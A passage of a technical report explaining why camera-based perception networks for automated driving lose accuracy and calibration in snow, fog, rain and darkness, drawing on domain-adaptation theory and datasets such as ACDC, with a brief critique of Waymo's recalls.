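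Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo kept driving after quick fixes for problems with floods, work zones and stopped school buses. In each case, more incidents followed. He doubts that a company can track every real-world hazard closely enough to keep its cars away. He wrote this after the June recall, and the events of November support his argument.

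Koopman also objects that the recalls came only after prominent news stories, despite weeks or months of earlier incidents. He acknowledges that this timing does not prove that publicity caused the recalls. His criticism fits the flood recall less well, since that filing lists a single event and a decision to recall four days later.

Koopman's criticism can hold even when the crash rate is low, because a car that passes close to workers in a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. The rate also averages over all of a fleet's driving, most of it on ordinary streets. But the list of incidents does not give a failure rate for work zones either, because Waymo's filing does not include the number its cars handled correctly.

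## Why do trained networks fail on scenes unlike their training data?

Training lowers a network's average error on pictures like those in its training set, but it doesn't limit the error on other pictures. For this reason, two of the summer-trained lane detectors in SnowyLane did much worse in light snow, even though the lane lines were still visible.

### What training minimises

Let x be a picture and y the correct answer for it, such as the position of a lane line. The training pictures and their answers come from a source distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of x and y. Training searches for the network with the lowest average error on this distribution, called the source error. On the road, the car's pictures come from a target distribution, and its safety depends on the network's average error on that distribution, called the target error. If the two distributions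 are the same and there are enough training pictures, a low source error usually means a low target error.

An average error rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a network is wrong on 2% of pictures in clear weather and 30% in snow. For a fleet that meets snow 1% of the time, its average error is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or 2.28%. For a fleet that meets snow 30% of the time, it is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30%, or 10.4%.

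For the fleet that rarely drives in snow, reducing the clear-weather error from 2% to 1.7% lowers the average error about as much as eliminating every error in snow would. A developer who compares networks only by average error therefore has little reason to improve performance in snow.

### When only the pictures change

The simplest kind of distribution shift is covariate shift. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a change in p(x), the probability of each picture, while p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the picture, stays the same. Light fog, rain and falling snow mostly fit this definition, because people would label a pedestrian in a snow shower the same way as one in summer.

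The assumption can fail when snow changes where cars should drive. After a snowfall, drivers often follow the ruts left by other cars, which may run half a metre to one side of the painted lane. Even if wind has cleared the lines, so that they look as they did in summer, the right path no longer runs midway between them. A network that predicts the car's path then needs a new rule, though one that only finds the painted lines does not. If the picture also shows the ruts, a single rule may work in both seasons, but a network cannot learn it from summer pictures.

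Sometimes even the whole image does not contain enough information to identify the road surface. A dark, shiny patch on the road is almost certainly water in July but could be ice in January. The pixels may be identical, but the probability of ice given the image, p(ice|x), is higher in January. Training on more images of summer puddles would not help, but a temperature reading might.

### Giving rare pictures more weight

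Under covariate shift, a developer can correct the average by importance weighting. The training program multiplies the penalty for each picture by

w(x) = p(x) in use / p(x) in training

If snow appears in 1% of the training pictures and 30% of the pictures taken on the road, each snowy training picture gets a weight of 0.30/0.01, or 30, and each clear one gets 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The weighted average error on the training pictures then equals the average error the fleet would have on the road, at least if the snowy training pictures resemble the snowy pictures taken there.

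The correction makes the result depend heavily on a small number of pictures. In a training set of 100,000, the 1,000 snowy pictures would carry 30% of the total weight, and one wrong label among them would count as much as 42 wrong labels among the clear ones. By a standard formula, an average over the weighted set would be about as precise as one over 10,500 equally weighted pictures. Weighting may also change little in a large network that already labels almost every training picture correctly, because the penalties it multiplies are already close to zero.

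If the training set contains no snow, the weighting method fails completely. The probability of a snowy picture in training is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and there is no snowy picture to weight.

No training method can guarantee a low error in new conditions from clear-weather pictures alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, proves this by describing two target problems with the same source data but different correct answers. For example, two towns might look identical in summer. In winter, ploughs pile snow on the left of the road in one town and on the right in the other, and fresh snow then makes both streets look the same. Training on summer pictures produces the same network for both towns, so it must be wrong in at least one.

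The proof covers a worst case, and it only rules out a guarantee based on summer pictures alone. Real winter streets keep many of their summer features, so a network trained on summer pictures may still perform well on them.

### A limit on the error in new conditions

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on the target error. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), which applies it to text, gives it in this form:

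Target error ≤ source error + ½·divergence + λ

Two networks of the same design can disagree with each other at different rates on clear and snowy pictures. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates that any pair of such networks can produce. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest combined error on clear and snowy pictures that a single network of this design could achieve.

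The proof takes three steps. Call the network with the lowest combined error the ideal network.

1. In snow, the trained network's error is at most the ideal network's error plus the rate at which the two disagree.
2. Their disagreement in snow is at most their disagreement in clear weather plus half the divergence.
3. Their disagreement in clear weather is at most the sum of their errors there, because they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong.

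Adding these up gives the bound, with the ideal network's errors in snow and clear weather forming λ.

Suppose the trained network has an error of 2% in clear weather, and the ideal network has errors of 1% in clear weather and 4% in snow, so λ is 5%. Suppose also that the pair of networks whose rate of disagreement changes most between clear and snowy pictures disagrees on 5% of the clear ones and 60% of the snowy ones. Half the divergence is then 55%, and the bound on the trained network's error in snow is 2% + 55% + 5%, or 62%. The bound holds whether that error is 6% or 30%.

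For large networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. A design flexible enough to recognise snow may include two networks that agree on every clear picture and disagree on every snowy one. Half the divergence is then 100%, so the bound allows any error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the bound is loose whenever a classifier can easily tell the two sets apart. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the divergence is hard to estimate because it requires a search over every pair of networks. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring λ usually requires some labelled pictures from the new conditions. A developer who has those pictures can use them to measure the target error directly.

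The bound still helps diagnose failures. A high source error means that ordinary training failed. If the source error and λ are both low, a good network for snow exists, but training on clear pictures did not find it. If λ is high, no network of this design does well in both conditions, either because the conditions need different rules or because the snowy pictures lack the necessary information.

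Some training methods try to reduce the divergence by making the network represent clear and snowy pictures in the same way. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns that this also changes λ, which researchers usually assume to be small. For instance, if the representation no longer indicates whether it is winter, the network cannot use the season as evidence that a shiny patch may be ice.

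### Texture and small details

The theory does not explain which features of a picture a network relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

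The team then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave the answer that matched the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of distortion the team tried, except blur. Relying on shape would matter on a snowy road, where asphalt, grass and roofs lose their usual textures but many outlines remain.

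Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so texture filled more of the picture, and that the skin contained pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of clue at a time. A traditionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. When they destroyed small shapes by cutting each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the tiles, the network kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. With modern training, it kept 62%. Shuffling small tiles also breaks up the overall outline, so this test does not isolate small shapes perfectly, but the network kept 83% when the grid was a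 coarser 3 × 3.

The two teams disagree about texture, but in both experiments older networks depended more than people did on small details. Weather damages these details too. A raindrop makes a short stretch of lane line look bent, and snow on a parked car hides the edges of its windows. Neither team tested real weather. ImageNet-C is a version of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures with artificial noise, blur, weather and other distortions. According to figures from Schneider and colleagues, training with repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39% to 45%. These figures are averages over all the distortions, so they do not show how much the training helped in artificial weather. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a preference for shape or texture does not reliably predict how well a network copes with new conditions.

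### Clues from the surroundings

A network can also learn a shortcut, a clue that points to the right answer in the training pictures but not in new conditions. For example, the roadside-post detectors in SnowyLane relied on green vegetation behind the white posts.

Context can work in the same way. Suppose a simplified detector scores a possible pedestrian by starting at −1.5, then adding 1 point for a person-shaped outline and 2 for pavement under the feet. A pedestrian on the pavement scores 1.5, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), converts to a probability of 82%. When snow buries the pavement and the pedestrian walks in the road, the score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. If the detector reports only pedestrians with a probability above 50%, it misses this one, even though the outline is as clear as before.

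Training does not discourage a network from using pavement to find pedestrians, because this works in the training pictures. More pictures of the same kind only reinforce the shortcut. The developer needs pictures in which pavement does not predict where pedestrians are, such as pictures of pedestrians on snowy roads.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes many shortcuts to fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel. It argues that new conditions mainly alter these patterns, which networks had used to reach overconfident answers. Blurring images during training removes some of the shortcuts but also some detail the network needs. The paper's explanation fits sensor noise and raindrops better than fog or snow on the ground, which also change large areas of the image.

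### Stored averages that no longer fit

Many networks use batch normalisation to rescale their internal values. For each feature, such as the response to a certain kind of edge, the network subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it calculates both from the current batch of pictures. Afterwards, it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation from the whole training set.

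Suppose a network's responses to edges have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear pictures. If the edge of a car produces a response of 14, the network normalizes it to (14 − 10)/4, or +1. In fog, responses weaken to a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the same edge produces 8. The network still uses the stored mean and standard deviation from clear pictures, so it normalizes this response to (8 − 10)/4, or −0.5. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which removes the edge even though it stands out from the rest of the foggy picture as much as before. Using the mean and standard deviation of foggy pictures would make the normalized response +1 again.

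Schneider and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations from the distorted pictures in ImageNet-C, without using labels or changing weights. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. When they recalculated from only eight pictures at a time and combined the results with the stored values, accuracy was 49%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found a similar improvement.

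The network had therefore learned features that still worked on distorted pictures, but badly scaled values kept it from using them. The scaling problem explains only part of the failure, because the corrected network was still wrong about half the time.

The improvement also depended on how many images the network was trained on. The table gives the error as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, a 2012 network, so lower is better.

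| Network and training pictures | Stored values | Recalculated values |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1.2 million | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1.2 million | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Larger ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion | 45.7 | 47.3 |

Recalculating the normalisation values no longer helped networks trained on billions of pictures, and it slightly harmed the largest one. Many recent networks use other kinds of normalisation that calculate these values afresh for each picture. They avoid this mismatch but may still suffer the failures that remain after it is corrected.

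### High confidence in wrong answers

A network's failures would do less harm if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 90 out of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. If only 60 are correct in snow, the network is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average size of this gap across groups of answers with similar confidence, counting both overconfidence and underconfidence.

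Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell and calibration worsened. The table gives the calibration error across the distorted versions of ImageNet, in percentage points:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
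| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ten networks averaged | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant chosen on undistorted pictures worked well on those pictures but corrected the probabilities too little under strong distortion. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks worked better, probably because the networks tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. Five networks gave most of the benefit but needed five times as much computation as one.

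Ovadia and colleagues also showed pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. Most methods still produced confident answers, which were all wrong because the networks could only answer with digits. A network calculates its probabilities only by comparing the known classes with one another, without measuring how far the picture is from the training data. A letter that looks slightly more like a 4 than like any other digit can therefore still get a high probability for 4.

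A network is overconfident if its accuracy falls further than its confidence does, so an overconfident network's confidence can still fall. In the fog test with drones, the detector's confidence dropped until it stopped reporting the objects.

On road scenes, how much calibration worsens in unfamiliar conditions depends on the detector. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime pictures and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*). The three YOLO detectors had calibration errors of about 2 percentage points or less in every condition. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 20 points in clear weather to between 24 and 28, and DETR's rose from 44 to between 53 and 58.

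The low YOLO figures offer limited reassurance, because the measure counts only the boxes a detector reports and leaves out pedestrians the detector misses. The clear and bad-weather pictures also came from different datasets, so the weather may not be the only cause of the changes.

### Do large pretrained models avoid these failures?

Most of these experiments used networks trained on about a million images or fewer. Developers now often adapt a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge and varied dataset, to their task. Recent studies find that such models are better calibrated in unfamiliar conditions, though much of this evidence comes from outside driving.

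*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones on 97 altered versions of ImageNet. The newer networks were underconfident on familiar pictures. Stronger distortions reduced their accuracy but also their calibration error. As in the older networks, the distortions raised confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the newer networks' initial underconfidence.

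Good calibration in this case came partly from two errors that offset each other, so correcting one could make calibration worse. Among the newer networks, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points on familiar pictures but raised EVA's by 3.4 points under the strongest distortions. A developer who calibrates a network in clear weather could therefore make its confidence less reliable in a storm.

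Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real changes, such as new hospital scanners and wildlife pictures from new places, instead of artificial distortions. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks. Those that started from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several of them worked best. But Hekler and colleagues found that results from web photographs carried over poorly to medical pictures, so neither study shows how reliable a foundation model's confidence would be on a snowy street.

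In Schneider's test, networks trained on 3.5 billion pictures made far fewer errors on distorted pictures than the same design trained on 1.2 million. Place recognition on the Nordland railway also improved greatly when researchers built on the pretrained model DINOv2. Part of the reason may be that a collection of billions of web pictures probably contains a great deal of snow, so a snowy street is less unfamiliar to a network trained on it. Large-scale pretraining adds more conditions to the training data, but it may help less with rare combinations, such as a half-removed lane line under slush.

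### Is the picture unfamiliar, or is the information missing?

When a network gives a wrong answer in bad weather, the image may have been unlike its training data, or it may have lacked the necessary information. The error alone does not show which, but testing people, or a network trained on that kind of weather, on the same image can help. If either can do the task, the information was there, and the original network failed because of distribution shift.

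In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and networks recognised objects in pictures with laboratory distortions. People did much better than standard networks on noisy pictures. A network trained on one kind of noise beat people on that noise, so the pictures still contained enough information. The team also tested whether this training carried over to other noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to guessing on pictures with uniform noise.

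Networks trained on eight image distortions did well on all eight but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on a kind of noise left out of training. Random guessing would score 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. According to *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, earlier work found that training with random noise even made a network less robust to fog and low contrast.

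The simulated fog in FogDrive allows the same comparison for cars. Training on fog raised recall at 50 metres' visibility from 25% to 59%, so at least 34 percentage points of the misses were due to a lack of fog in training rather than information missing from the images. Fog may not have hidden all of the remaining 41% of cars, because the detector may also miss small or distant ones in clear air.

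Passing the test can be misleading if the network can predict the right answer without the image, as UFLD could because it had memorised the road layout. The test therefore needs roads with different layouts. People must also work from the same single image as the network, because someone who knows the street, or has a summer photograph of it, can draw a lane line without any evidence for it in the snowy picture.

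A missed detection is harder to interpret than a successful one. If people and a weather-trained network both miss a pedestrian, the image probably lacks the information needed to detect the pedestrian, but a better network might still find a faint pattern. That the information is missing can be proved only from the physics of the camera, as when a traffic light and the sky around it both saturate the sensor and are recorded at the same maximum value.

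Many bad-weather pictures both look unlike the training data and hide some of the objects in the scene. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a set of snowy scenes. A network trained on clear-weather pictures finds 50, and one trained on snowy pictures finds the same 50 and 25 more. Human viewers find another 10 that both networks missed. At least 85 pedestrians were recognisable from the pictures, so better training could in principle recover 35 of the 50 that the first network missed. For the other 15, the car may need a different sensor, an earlier frame or a lower speed.

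## How much accuracy is lost in real bad weather?

A segmentation network trained on clear days can lose more than half its score in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) tested networks on 2,000 street pictures taken in these conditions. HRNet, a leading network of the time, scored 80% mIoU on the clear-day pictures of Cityscapes but only 35% on the *ACDC* pictures. After training on other pictures from the same conditions, it scored 75%.

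Training therefore recovered most of the loss, which suggests that distribution shift caused more of it than missing information did. It is harder to tell how much more, partly because the two sets of pictures differ in more than the weather.

### Labelling what people cannot see

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires correct labels, and in bad weather people often can't supply them from the picture alone. An annotator who can't make out a car in the fog will leave it unlabeled, so missing it doesn't lower the detector's score. Suppose a set of foggy pictures contains 100 cars, and the annotators can't see 30 of them. They label the other 70, and the detector finds 56 of those. Its measured recall is 80%, although it found only 56% of the cars.

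Guessing causes the opposite problem. If an annotator marks a snow-covered pavement as road, a network that correctly labels it as pavement loses points.

BDD100K, a large American collection of driving pictures, contains little bad weather. Among the 10,000 pictures in which it labels every pixel, Sakaridis and colleagues found 765 with snow, 213 with rain, 23 with fog and 345 taken at night. They warn that the labels contain severe errors, and note that the annotators treated these pictures like any others. Night is much more common in the part of BDD100K made for object detection, where it accounts for 40% of the pictures.

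### How ACDC pairs bad weather with clear weather

To make ACDC, the team recorded several days of driving in Switzerland, mostly in towns. Each drive had only one bad condition, so the foggy drives took place in daylight without rain or snow. The team kept the stretches where the condition was intense and drove the same routes again on clear days. Software then matched the GPS tracks of the two drives to pair every bad-weather picture with a clear one taken from almost the same spot.

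The collection has 4,006 labelled pictures, about 1,000 for each condition. Half are for testing and were taken in different places from the training pictures, so a network cannot do well by memorising a street.

Professional annotators labelled each picture in two stages. They first worked from the bad-weather picture alone and left blank any pixel they were unsure of. They then received the clear picture and the bad-weather video, filled in what they could and corrected their mistakes. In one snowy picture, they left a patch of ground at the lower right blank until they saw in the clear picture that it was road. The work took 3.3 hours per picture on average, about twice as long as for Cityscapes.

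Pixels whose label changed between the two stages are mapped as uncertain, because the bad-weather picture alone was not enough for a person to label them. Pixels that were still unclear after the second stage are excluded from the scores.

This method works best for stationary objects. The clear-weather image comes from a different drive, so it can show a kerb hidden under the snow but not a car that was passing through the fog. For moving objects, the annotators had only the bad-weather video. The video helps if the car comes closer in a later frame, but a car that stayed hidden in the fog throughout probably has no label.

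### Scores by condition

The table gives the mIoU of two networks on ACDC's test images, first after training on Cityscapes and then after training on all four of ACDC's conditions.

| Network and training pictures | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38% | 21% | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| HRNet, ACDC | 75% | 65% | 78% | 76% | 75% |
| RefineNet, Cityscapes | 46% | 29% | 53% | 43% | 44% |
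| RefineNet, ACDC | 66% | 56% | 69% | 66% | 65% |

Night was the hardest condition for both networks, with either kind of training. Rain was the easiest.

A good score in clear weather did not predict a good one in bad weather. HRNet was newer and stronger than RefineNet, but after training on Cityscapes it scored lower than RefineNet on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets, it scored 75% on ACDC and 81% on Cityscapes, and the Cityscapes score was slightly higher than when they trained it on Cityscapes alone.

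Some classes remained difficult even for networks trained on the same weather they were tested in. The team trained a separate copy of another network, DeepLabv3+, for each of the four conditions. The snow copy scored lowest on road (92%) and pavement (71%), probably because the two look alike under snow. The fog copy scored 54% on people and 40% on bicycles, compared with 78% and 69% for the snow copy. Distant people and bicycles cover few pixels, and fog also reduces their contrast.

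All these scores are from 2021. Networks built on large pretrained models probably lose less accuracy, since large-scale pretraining helped on artificially distorted photographs and on footage from the Nordland railway.

### How much of the loss is missing information?

HRNet's score fell by 45 points from Cityscapes to ACDC, and training on ACDC recovered 40 of them, or 88%. DeepLabv2, an older network, fell from 65% to 38%, and the same training raised it to 55%, recovering only 64% of the loss.

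Missing information explains only some of the points that training did not recover. ACDC has only 1,600 training pictures, and more might have raised the scores further. Its streets may also be harder to label than those in Cityscapes, whatever the weather.

Weather does not account for all the accuracy recovered by training on ACDC, because the network also adapts to the camera. ACDC's images come from a GoPro, a consumer action camera that records 8-bit video, while Cityscapes used different cameras. Sakaridis and colleagues point out that both datasets come from central Europe, which limits the differences between the streets but not between the cameras.

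One experiment in the ACDC paper suggests how much differences in camera and location might matter. In snow, DeepLabv3+ scored 42% after training on Cityscapes and 71% after training on ACDC's snowy pictures. Training only on ACDC's foggy pictures, which contain no snow, raised the score to 59%, more than half of the improvement. Fog and snow both lower contrast, which may explain part of this gain, but the camera and the Swiss streets were also the same. Testing the Cityscapes-trained network on ACDC's clear-weather pictures of those streets would have been a direct check, but the 2021 edition had labels only for the bad-weather pictures.

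ACDC has an alternative score, based on its map of uncertain regions, that gives a network credit for marking a pixel as unreadable if the annotators could not read it either. If DeepLabv3+ is assumed to know exactly which pixels are uncertain, this score is higher than its ordinary score by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow. The gains for RefineNet are almost the same.

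By this measure, missing information matters most at night and in fog, and much less in rain and snow. The measure is rough because a network can often label an unreadable patch correctly from its position. For example, a white area between two rows of parked cars is probably road. The measure also leaves out objects that nobody labeled.

### Other collections of real bad weather

The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions data set, published in 2020, contains 7,000 labelled frames from winter drives around Waterloo, Ontario. The car carried eight cameras and a lidar. *Seeing Through Fog*, from the same year, uses data from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. Its car had a camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera. A gated camera sends out infrared flashes and records only the light that returns after a set delay, which removes the glare from nearby fog.

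Both collections mark objects with boxes instead of labelling every pixel, so they are suitable for testing detectors but not for testing whether a network confuses the pavement with the road. The extra sensors can help annotators, because lidar may capture the shape of a car that the camera barely recorded. However, lidar also loses points in dense fog or heavy snow.

MUSES, by Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It has 2,500 pictures, labelled with a class for every pixel and an outline for each object, and synchronised recordings from other sensors. These recordings are meant to improve both the labels in difficult conditions and the networks trained on them.

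### Object detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin and colleagues measured how well five detectors found objects, as well as their calibration. They trained each detector on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K and tested it on ACDC without any adjustment. The table gives the AP for three of the detectors, averaged over cars, buses, lorries and people. A box counted only if its IoU with the object was more than 50%.

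| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68% | 69% | 52% | 52% | 32% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 60% | 45% | 47% | 28% |
| DETR | 28% | 27% | 18% | 21% | 10% |

Night again lowered AP the most, cutting it by at least half for every detector. Surprisingly, two of these detectors did slightly better in fog than in clear weather, but in FogDrive's simulated scenes, fog alone cut recall by more than half.

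The choice of pictures probably explains the difference. The clear test pictures come from BDD100K and have 11 labelled cars each on average, while the foggy ones come from ACDC and have about four. Crowded scenes contain more small and partly hidden cars, which are hard to detect in any weather. In the foggy pictures, the cars hardest to detect may also be missing from the labels because the labellers couldn't see them.

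Rare vehicles also have a large effect on the average. The foggy pictures contain 23 buses and 2,134 cars, yet each class counts for a quarter of the score. YOLO11m detected cars as well in snow (84% AP) as in clear weather (83%). About nine-tenths of its overall loss in snow came from buses and lorries, and the snowy pictures contain only 68 buses and 173 lorries. Swiss buses also look different from the American ones in the training pictures, so snow may not be the main reason for the misses.

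Results for pedestrians are a better guide to safety, and the test includes more of them. YOLO11m's AP for people was 64% in clear weather, 58% in snow, 57% in fog, 49% in rain and 42% at night. Its recall, the share of people it detected, fell from 55% in clear weather to 36% at night. The rain figures are less certain because the study lists 1,661 rainy ACDC pictures, while the 2021 edition of ACDC had only 1,000.

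Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the share of their clear-weather AP that they kept. Faster R-CNN came first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%. This ranking is misleading for driving, because YOLO11m had the higher AP in every condition. Faster R-CNN kept a larger share partly because its clear-weather AP was lower.

### Fog, darkness and a parked ambulance

Vassilev and colleagues ran most of their stop-sign tests in a simulator. The first set covered 972 scenes, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. The team recorded the average confidence of the five detectors and how much the detectors disagreed.

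Fog and a low sun did the most harm. YOLOv8's confidence fell as fog increased, whether or not something hid the sign, and its results varied most when the densest fog coincided with the lowest sun. The lowest sun was below the horizon, as in the team's glare test, so that last result concerns darkness. It agrees with the ACDC results, in which night was the hardest condition.

Some of the study's worst cases have little to do with weather. In one clear daytime scene, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, and average confidence reached the required level only when the car was less than 14 metres away, about half its stopping distance. Heavy rain at night shortened that distance by about a metre, to about 12.5 metres, but the ambulance alone had already made a normal stop impossible.

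The team also ran a much smaller set of tests with a camera on a real car, and reports that perception worsened, as in the simulation.

### Can vision-language models judge what a sensor can see?

Some developers are building driving software on vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer questions in words. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such models with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 moments from K-Radar, a collection of real drives in clear weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. For each moment, the models received the camera picture and two overhead views made from the lidar and radar data.

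GPT-5, a 2025 model, correctly answered 44% of the questions about whether a given sensor could observe an object fully, partly or not at all, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 54%. They scored 19% and 28% on questions about which sensor gave the most reliable view of an object.

Both scored far higher, at 92% and almost 100%, when asked what the car should do in poor visibility. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the need for caution but cannot identify exactly what is risky. The cautious answer may also be easy to spot. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, chose it more than 99% of the time but correctly answered fewer than 14% of the questions about what a sensor could observe.

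According to the paper, bad weather clearly reduced the models' ability to judge what a sensor could observe. The scores for individual conditions are less consistent:

| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 39% | 54% | 48% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 52% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 39% | 42% | 44% | 35% |
| Dolphins | 51% | 48% | 28% | 23% | 40% |

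Dolphins, a model made for driving, did much worse in sleet and snow than in normal weather, but GPT-5 did better in both. Two other models have identical scores in all five conditions, which suggests a copying error. One of them, Perception-R1, scored 46% on these questions overall, although it scored no higher than 14% in any single condition.

The labels are also open to question. Two AI models first assessed how well each sensor could observe each object, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then refined their assessments. People checked the finished questions and corrected mistakes. Gemini scored highest among the models not trained on the benchmark, but part of its lead may come from having helped write the labels.

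### What the scores leave out

Fog varies widely in density, and most of these collections don't record how dense it was. By the standard fog formula, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast if visibility is 100 metres and 74% if it is 500 metres. ACDC uses stretches of road chosen for their intense fog but doesn't give visibility in metres, so a developer cannot use its scores to work out at what visibility a car should slow down or stop.

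The worst weather is missing from the datasets because someone had to drive the car that recorded the pictures, and in a whiteout drivers stay at home or the police close the road. An automated car could still be caught in such weather partway through a trip, though it may not need to set off in it. Common combinations of conditions are missing too. ACDC's four conditions don't overlap, so it has no snowy nights, although much winter driving takes place after dark.

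The collections also cover few places. All of ACDC comes from Switzerland, and the Canadian winter drives come from one part of Ontario. Snow hides different things on a narrow Swiss street than on a wide suburban road with no kerb.

An average score doesn't show which objects the network missed. A parked car 80 metres away counts as much in a detector's recall as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The car also has to detect objects sooner in bad weather, because it needs more distance to stop on a slippery road. A car travelling at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on slippery wet asphalt, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 65 pixels high at 26 metres and 33 pixels at 51 metres. A detector with the same AP in rain as in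 dry weather could therefore still find the pedestrian too late. The simulated tests with the stop sign used the dry stopping distance even in heavy rain.

Scores for single frames can also make a system look worse than it is, because a car's camera captures many frames of the same object. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 40% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in five frames in a row only 1% of the time. Misses caused by snowflakes and raindrops are the closest to independent, because the flakes and drops hide different pixels in each frame. A fog bank or a dark coat at night affects every frame in much the same way, so a detector that misses the pedestrian once will probably miss them again until the car is closer.

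## Can artificial weather stand in for the real thing in tests?

Unlike the comparison of ACDC with Cityscapes, a test with artificial weather can change the weather and nothing else. A tester adds fog to a clear picture and runs the same network on both versions, so any difference in output must come from the added fog. The original labels still apply, even to cars the fog now hides. However, such a test contains only the effects its designers put in.

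### Filters of increasing strength

The easiest way to create artificial weather is to run clear pictures through a filter. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) applied 15 filters, each at five strengths, to three collections of pictures. Some filters imitate snow, frost or fog, and others blur, sensor noise or heavy compression. The snow filter whitens the picture and adds streaks, while the fog filter lays a cloudy pattern over it regardless of how far away objects are.

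The team averaged a detector's average precision (AP) over all 75 combinations and divided it by the AP on the original pictures. On Cityscapes, the AP of Faster R-CNN fell from 36% to 12%, a third of its original value. How much a filter changed the pixels did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. Random specks change few pixels but do far more damage than the fog filter, which changes almost every pixel but leaves outlines intact.

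Developers have since extended the method to cars with several cameras. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 33 models with eight kinds of disturbance at three strengths, using a total of 866,736 pictures. The table gives results for four camera-only detectors, averaged over the three strengths. The score combines AP with errors in each object's position, size, direction and speed.

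| Detector | Original | Fog | Darkness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 52% | 41% | 25% | 19% |
| PETR | 46% | 37% | 23% | 26% |
| DETR3D | 42% | 39% | 28% | 19% |
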